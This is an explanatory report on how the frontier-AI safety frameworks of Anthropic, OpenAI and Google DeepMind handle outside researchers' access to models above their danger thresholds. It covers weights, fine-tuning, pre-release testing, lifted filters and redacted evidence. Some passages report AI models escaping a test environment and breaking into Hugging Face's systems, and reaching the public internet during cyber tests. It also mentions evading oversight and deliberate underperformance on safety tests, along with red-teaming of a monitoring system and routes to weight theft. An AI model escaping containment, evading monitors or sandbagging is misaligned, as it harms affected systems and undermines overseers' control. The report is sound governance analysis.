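# Outside researcher access to AI models above the danger thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

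## Three safety frameworks and five kinds of research access

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable artificial intelligence models. Each company publishes a safety framework, a document on how it will handle a model that becomes dangerous. The current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). They share the basic rule that the more dangerous a model's abilities are, the stronger the protections around it must be.

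Those protections mostly target thieves and attackers, but they also affect outsiders who want to study the model for good reasons. A control that stops a spy from copying a model also stops a university group from examining a copy. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body to which all three companies belong, considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models that are close to a danger threshold or past it. Companies therefore guard most closely the models that outsiders have most reason to examine. What an outside researcher can still do with such a model depends on the kind of access, who is asking, and what the company has put in writing.

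### Models, weights and filters

A frontier model is one at or near the best available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Google applies it to models whose general capabilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models.

Such a model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that fix how strongly each unit affects the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake on an example, to improve its performance, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.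 Copying the finished weights takes far less, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model and alter it freely, so the three companies keep the weights of their leading models to themselves. Everyone else reaches those models through an app or an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text and get answers back.

Fine-tuning is additional training on a chosen set of examples, and is much shorter than the original training. Developers use it to turn a raw model into a useful assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who can fine-tune a model can also train it to stop refusing. Developers sometimes want a version without refusals, known as a helpful-only model, because testers can't learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task.

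A model's trained refusals are part of its weights. A classifier guard is a separate filter that scans what the user sends and what the model writes, and blocks whatever it identifies as dangerous. A company can switch off the guard for one customer, such as a researcher, without changing the model, but that customer will still encounter the trained refusals.

A model is deployed externally when people outside the company use it, and internally when only the developer's own staff and systems do. Some models spend months in internal use before release, and a developer may never release a particular model.

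### How a safety framework works

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but Anthropic addresses that requirement in a separate document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

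Each framework starts with capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company then runs tests, called evaluations, to see whether a model has reached a threshold. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, to get a warning before a model reaches them.

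Each framework sets out protections for models that cross its thresholds. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs), and in April 2026 it added a lower tier for less severe harms. Anthropic lists its thresholds in a table, with its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For the more basic of its two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a package of classifier guards, jailbreak testing and security controls that it first applied to a model in May 2025.

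The protections fall into two groups. Deployment measures, such as classifier guards, limit what users can get out of a model. Security measures protect the weights from theft and tampering. Google says these are needed because someone with released or altered weights may be able to remove any safeguard that the company trained into the model or deployed with it. This is awkward for researchers, because a scientist who removes refusals to study the model's underlying behavior makes the same change a thief would, except with the company's permission.

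### Who the outside researchers are

An outside researcher is anyone who studies a model without working for its developer. In practice such people are in very different positions.

An academic with an ordinary account gets the same product as every other customer, after release and with refusals and filters in place. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators were in this position at the end of 2025, and only a select few had early or privileged access.

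Contracted evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are among those few. They work under agreements whose terms are rarely public, and they may receive a model before its release or a helpful-only version of it. They often have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo had for less than a week. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may also have a say over what evaluators publish. OpenAI supports its assessors in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

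*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2026 in which outside evaluators got access to a company's internal systems or staff. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the limits on the second investigation. Three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Even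 this is far more access than an academic with an account can expect. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

Government institutes probably have the widest access to the models themselves. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and their agreements with CAISI support testing in classified settings. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, under agreements with five companies, including the three discussed here. OpenAI has given the UK institute helpful-only models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and has let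 it switch off selected protections during tests.

### Five requests from a university group

A hypothetical safety research group at a university has competent people, some computing power of its own, an ordinary account and no contract with any developer. It wants to study a model that has crossed a danger threshold, and it asks the model's developer for five kinds of access.

1. To read the model's internal activity. As a model works on an answer, each layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, and the group could search them for signs of lying or of a hidden aim. Someone has to run the weights to produce these numbers, and the danger is that an outsider steals the weights or reconstructs parts of the model from what it sees.

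2. To fine-tune the model. The group could bring out abilities that ordinary questioning leaves hidden, and learn how easily the refusals come off. It would also end up with a version that assists with dangerous work, along with a recipe for making one.

3. To study the model before release. The group could find a serious flaw while the company still has time to fix it. Confidential details might leak or the launch might slip, and the company may change the model so much in the final weeks that the findings no longer apply.

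4. To query the model with the misuse filters lifted. The group could measure abilities that the filters conceal from an ordinary user. A dishonest member, or someone who broke into the group's account, could get the same dangerous answers.

5. To read the unredacted safety evidence. Anthropic, for instance, publishes periodic Risk Reports on its models with some passages blacked out, and the full text would let the group check whether the company's conclusions follow from its tests. A leak could expose trade secrets, or weaknesses in the safeguards that an attacker could use.

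Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment relevant to the request to read internal activity. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that the experimenters had hidden in it, while a team limited to the API did not. Lifting filters can lead to problems caused by the model as well as by the people using it. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests at two outside partners, under reduced safeguards.

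Researchers more often sort access by depth. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access (sending queries and reading the outputs) from white-box access (inspecting and changing the model's inner workings), and add "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and internal test results. Querying a model with its filters lifted is still black-box access, while reading activations and fine-tuning require deeper access. Seeing the unredacted evidence is outside-the-box access. Early access concerns timing and can be combined with any of these.

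Research access does not fit a single scale of depth because companies do not grant it one step at a time. OpenAI's list of what it gave the UK institute includes disabled protections but no weights. The investigators at OpenAI had desks inside the company but could not query the main model they were investigating. Treating access as five separate requests distinguishes such cases.

An outside group can use a model's weights without holding them. The company can run the model on its own servers and send the group only the activations, or it can fine-tune the model on the group's training examples. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access. A company that won't release its weights therefore still has to decide whether the group may read internal activity or fine-tune. Structured access reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it, because a determined outsider can work out some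 of a model's design from detailed outputs.

### Four answers a framework can give

A company writing a safety framework can treat each of these requests in one of four ways.

A safety framework can forbid a kind of access, but this takes an explicit rule, such as one that nobody outside the company may fine-tune a model above a certain threshold. Security commitments can be mistaken for such rules. Google commits to protecting weights against "unauthorized modification", which leaves open whom it might authorise, and it allows for releasing weights openly where it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

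The frameworks usually leave outside access to the company's discretion, and a group refused under such wording has no basis for appeal. Anthropic provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google "may engage" outside actors where appropriate.

Developers can also promise access, nearly always with conditions. Anthropic undertakes to give at least one external reviewer a Risk Report with almost nothing removed if the report covers models that have passed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic picks the reviewer, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, so the university group has no claim to this fuller version.

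Finally, a framework may not mention a request. Google refers to fine-tuning only as a safety measure that it applies itself, so its framework does not cover fine-tuning by outsiders. Google could still agree to such a request. For the group making it, this is close to discretion but weaker, because Google has not stated an intention to consider such requests.

These labels describe the text of a framework, and a company can do more or less than it has written there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his commitment to embedded evaluators in a public statement, outside the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies can also change the promises in their frameworks. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since February 2026.

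## The thresholds and the models that have crossed them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their capability thresholds differently, so an ability that crosses one company's threshold may not cross another's. The current definitions are condensed below, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google: CCLs |
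|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | *Non-novel weapons:* significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *Novel weapons:* replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design and use a new weapon. | Gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat. | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, produces a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. | *CBRN uplift level 1:* helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
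| Cyberattacks | No threshold. | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation. | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone. | *Cyber uplift level 1:* helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
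| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. | *Acceleration level 1:* has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. *Automation level 1:* can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost. |

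### Where the definitions diverge

The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons look the most alike. All three companies worry about people of modest means or training who could make a weapon only with a model's help. But they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world whose best models are those of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, the thresholds don't rise each time a more capable model becomes publicly available.

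The companies' thresholds also refer to different amounts of damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, and Google gives no number.

OpenAI's Critical level has no direct counterpart at the other two companies. OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase existing risks, and Critical for those that open a new route to severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes a similar ability, but its planned response is very different. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and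 to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to such a weapon. Google has one CCL for CBRN and one for cyberattacks, so a Gemini model could go far beyond either without reaching another threshold.

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a Claude model that could break into well-defended systems unaided would not cross any threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy on that ground alone. Anthropic can still restrict such a model under the other rules it uses for risks outside the policy, including its Usage Policy. A researcher would have to look in those rules for the terms.

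The companies disagree about how much acceleration in AI research is dangerous. Anthropic sets its threshold at double the normal rate of progress. In its example, developers in a normal year triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a 9-fold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

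OpenAI's Critical level is roughly five times the pace of 2024, which would mean a new generation of model in about four weeks. Google gives no multiple. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling in the pace of progress that the company expects, as well as one it observes. Google's acceleration threshold applies to a model that has already sped up progress. OpenAI's speed test also measures progress that has already happened, though OpenAI could reach Critical sooner by building a superhuman research agent.

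The lower tier that Google added in April 2026 has two "tracked capability levels". One covers CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can understand its own setting and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google assesses the remaining risk at this tier but does not require a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), as it does at a CCL. A Gemini model can therefore be over one of Google's thresholds without reaching any CCL.

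A few thresholds fall outside the three shared domains. Anthropic has one for models that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. Google has an exploratory CCL for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new since 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It studies other worrying abilities without setting High and Critical levels for them, including deliberate underperformance in safety tests and help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Google includes help with those weapons in its CBRN threshold.

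### From fixed safety levels to arguments

Under its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic matched each level of capability with a numbered set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined.

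Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, one of which was that the tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a pass did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

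Another reason was that governments had moved slowly, although Anthropic had hoped they would act as models crossed thresholds. The last reason was that some of the higher protections looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation that grades how well developers protect their model weights, had judged that its top grade, SL5, was not currently possible.

Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3, but only for protections it already has in place. For future models, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make and leaves the choice of controls open. At the novel-weapons threshold, for example, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

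There is a reasonable case for the change, since a list of controls from 2023 could easily be wrong for a model built in 2026. But it makes checking harder for outsiders, who can much more easily tell whether a company has a listed control than whether its argument is strong. Anthropic accepts that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

The rewrite also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. In its view, if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore presents the recommendations as a goal and says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

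The gap between Anthropic's plans and its own recommendations grows with the danger. The gap is small for known biological and chemical weapons, because Anthropic expects its ASL-3 protections to satisfy its recommendation. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

For automated AI research, it recommends that developers be able to argue that not even a leading state could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. The same should hold for malicious insiders, and Anthropic wants controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive. Its own plan for this threshold is a set of projects:

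- ambitious research into protecting models from the best-resourced attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious conduct by staff or by other AI systems;
- systematic assessments of whether Claude has dangerous tendencies;
- in-house testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them.

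Anthropic had launched the security research by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal for in-house testing on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties on biological weapons classifiers.

Anthropic kept a firmer promise for a few situations. If it has, or will imminently have, a model over the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors have strong protections. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

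The companies revise their frameworks often enough that a threshold's wording has to be cited with its date. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023. Google has issued four, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI published its first in December 2023 and its second in April 2025, which made AI self-improvement a separate category.

Anthropic made some of its revisions shortly before it applied the revised wording. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand, and it first applied ASL-3 later that month. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through a theft. It also revised the AI research threshold in April and July 2026, and in November it said it had met that threshold. The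 July revision made the threshold harder to cross by clarifying that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

### Which models have crossed

The earliest crossings were declared as a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web, as its first High model in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. It makes little practical difference to a researcher whether a company is certain of the danger or only unable to rule it out, because the protections are the same.

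GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, followed in February 2026 as OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws had become public only between June and August.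 Astra took control of the software much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then directed Astra at a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that, when the browser opened a file, broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

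This is strong evidence of skill, but it does not exactly match the written threshold, which refers to flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human involved. The published examples cover only a few systems, and OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the work, because the published test results come from a version of Astra with fewer restrictions on security work than the one OpenAI planned to give ordinary customers. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards, and then judged them sufficient for release.

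Google, by contrast, reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the CCLs, although it had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. That assessment is a year old and predates both the tracked levels and the Gemini 4 models, so it is a poor guide to Google's newest systems.

Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, are now normally above a threshold. A university group that asks for access to either company's best model is asking for one that already has the stronger protections. The frameworks' rules for dangerous models therefore apply to most research on the frontier.

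### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's most recent crossing concerns the pace of its research, and it has not tied this to any particular model. It announced the crossing in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive drafts. In the original filing, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

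The day before, Anthropic had published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company said there, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the threshold through the expected pace of progress, even if no existing model could replace its researchers.

Anthropic may have been close to the threshold for months. Its August Risk Report estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

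METR then studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase was due to AI itself. The estimate supports Anthropic's statement but does not settle it, because the threshold concerns AI capabilities in general and METR measured a narrower set of tasks.

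An S-1 is partly a sales document, and a company about to sell shares gains from the impression that its models will soon improve themselves. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November draft, attributes this reason for suspicion to sceptics. But Anthropic discussed the threshold in its risk warnings, where a false statement could expose it to legal claims. METR's findings also point in the same direction, and METR takes no payment for its assessments.

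The public can't check a determination based on forecasts. Zinner notes that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

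The consequences of crossing the threshold are also uncertain. Anthropic has promised external review of reports on a model it judges to be over this threshold, but it has not named such a model. In the filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

According to IT之家, Anthropic said in the 2 November draft that it was considering revising its policy to ensure that humans stay in control of frontier model development. It had not published a revision by 2 December, when it last updated its policy page, which still listed version 3.4 as the newest (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has been revising its framework since August 2026, though the conditions it applied to Astra in September match version 2 almost word for word. Google has committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

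## Access to model weights

The university group's request to read a model's internal activity, or activations, is subject to the companies' strictest protections. Those protections cover the model's weights, which are needed to compute the activations.

### Why companies guard weights so closely

If a customer misuses a model through an API, the company can suspend the account or tighten its filters. Neither step stops someone who has a copy of the weights, because they can run the model on their own computers, where the company cannot see how it is used. They can also make more copies, run the model without its classifier guards, and train it to stop refusing requests.

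According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), making a biological weapon takes a long time and often fails, so an attacker would need the model's help over many conversations. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a new jailbreak, which would cut that help short, but it cannot do this for a stolen copy of the model.

Using stolen weights also costs far less than training a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs under $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. A thief with $1,000 could therefore generate at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its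 layers fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights. These figures are old, but the gap is so wide that the argument doesn't depend on exact prices.

RAND says a leading AI model had leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice, by 2024. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Weights are easier to protect than most secrets. They fill terabytes of storage, so a large transfer stands out, and most work with a model doesn't require anyone to read them freely. A company's know-how is much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A company might therefore hesitate to let researchers work near a model even if they couldn't take the weights.

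### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each security level (SL) is the protection a company needs against the matching class of attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
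| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorists, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed standard for the top security level, describes attackers at that level as having expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

To decide which protections belong at which level, RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND first requires a protection at the lowest level where the attack it counters becomes feasible. The experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones, so the requirements for SL4 and SL5 are less certain.

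They did agree that insiders are a significant danger. RAND recommends reducing the number of people with authorised access to the weights, and it lists "organizationally approved access" alongside bribery and extortion as a way to steal them. A security team will therefore see a research programme that gives outsiders access to the weights as another route for theft, even if every researcher in it is honest.

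### Which attackers each company plans for

Anthropic named its attackers one by one. Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, as Anthropic wrote it in May 2025, the company had to be highly protected against:

- activist and criminal hackers;
- terrorist organisations;
- corporate spies;
- most of its own employees;
- state programmes that attack many targets with standard methods.

The standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that a model at this level would not make such attackers much more dangerous.

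ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3 mainly because version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded many insiders from the threats ASL-3 covered. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered threats from employees without such access.

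Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks are a greater danger than weight theft is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights private. The argument is much weaker if the thief publishes them, because a single theft then gives everyone a model without safeguards.

Anthropic's current policy does not repeat the list of attackers. The company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as robust as before, and describes the security protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls".

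Google recommends a security level for each of its CCLs. For the three misuse CCLs (CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation), it recommends "Security Level 2+", its own grade, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to SL2. Google's examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. It introduced this grade in April 2026, moving in the opposite direction from Anthropic on insiders.

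Google gives a reason for each level. It accepts that a leaked model with CBRN abilities could do great damage, but argues that the people who would gain most from its help are unlikely to be able to steal it. This has the same weakness as Anthropic's argument, because one person could steal the weights and another could use them. For cyberattacks, Google acknowledges that well-funded states might want the model. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the harm, and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

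The security levels for AI research are higher. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, because a thief could use it to build more dangerous models. It chose SL3 over SL4 because it expects the speedup to come from whole systems of models and tools, which would make the weights alone less useful. It recommends SL4 for a model that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly surpass every other dangerous capability on Google's list.

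These levels are recommendations, and Google adopts RAND's goals for each one without committing to RAND's specific measures. Google can also accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for example because other companies apply the same security to similar models.

For High models, OpenAI requires security practices including layered defences, encryption, isolated workloads, continuous monitoring and regular outside audits. It does not use RAND's levels or list the kinds of attacker it must stop. An auditor could check each practice, but a reader can't tell from the list how capable a thief would have to be to get past them.

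Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no such list for Critical models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and it had to decide on the extra controls for that model while version 2 was still in force.

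### Who may reach the weights

The companies also restrict what authorised people can do. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This system, called two-party control, was one of more than 100 security controls that Anthropic introduced with ASL-3.

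Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model takes up 2 terabytes, a thief would need more than two days to copy it out at 10 megabytes per second, and more than three weeks at 1 megabyte per second. Slower copying gives the security team more time to notice and block it. In 2025, Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to finish before being caught. It has also said it may one day have to move the weights to machines with no outside connection.

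OpenAI follows the principle of least privilege, giving people only the access that their job, need to know and operational requirements justify. Access to High models in particular "must be strictly limited", with strong authentication and possibly further approvals.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal obligations, adds that OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, detailed logs and approval from several people. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. At Google's higher levels, SL3 may similarly include measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights alone, and SL4 may include measures that isolate the weights further.

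These rules do not bar outsiders. They require a reason, an approval and a record, and a company could provide all three for a visiting researcher. But the companies wrote the rules with employees in mind. A visitor has no job at OpenAI that would require access, so OpenAI would have to create a role for them.

A visiting researcher with temporary access to the Anthropic systems that process model weights would be in the same position as a "sophisticated insider", a threat the ASL-3 standard of May 2025 did not cover. Admitting the researcher would not have breached the standard, but Anthropic would have had to rely on careful vetting and on controls beyond those in the standard.

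### Google's exception for open release

Google's framework allows a model over a threshold to go ahead with less than the recommended security if Google decides that the benefits of openly releasing its weights outweigh the risks. This exception applies to every threshold, including the one for which Google recommends SL4.

The exception makes sense because a company gains nothing by guarding its own copies of a model's weights once it has published them. Without an exception, Google could not release a model above its danger thresholds even if the danger had become small. Open release would also let researchers read any activation, fine-tune the model as they liked and repeat each other's experiments without asking anyone's permission.

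Google does not explain which benefits count or how it would weigh them. The clause does not mention research, and Google does not require anyone outside the company to check its decision.

Even if the exception applies, Google must also conclude that the remaining risk of harm is acceptable before publishing weights, because publishing them is a form of external deployment. If the model has reached a CCL, Google must support that conclusion with a safety case. Acceptable risk would be hard to show, because Google warns that people with the weights may be able to remove any safeguard.

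For the misuse thresholds, Google's best argument would probably be that equally capable models with weaker protections are already public, a factor its framework allows it to consider. Google is therefore most likely to use the exception when researchers can already get similar weights elsewhere.

OpenAI treats the release of weights as a change that can require a new safety assessment, with tests that include fine-tuning. A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and OpenAI has no provision for weighing that risk against the benefits of openness.

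It does allow itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It may do so only if:

- this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- its own safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition would make it difficult to justify open release this way, because OpenAI could hardly publish its weights after a competitor had done so and still claim to be more protective than that competitor.

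Anthropic's policy has no exception for open release either. In a note in the May 2025 version, Anthropic warned that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass the required jailbreak tests if its weights were released, because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. The current policy omits the note, but Anthropic still plans to keep classifier guards on models over its biological and chemical thresholds, and it could not make people who downloaded the weights use them. Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but this general requirement does not create an exception for open release.

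### Three meanings of weight access

People use "weight access" for at least three different arrangements, and the risks differ greatly:

- **Holding a copy.** The company sends the weights to the researchers, who run them on their own computers.
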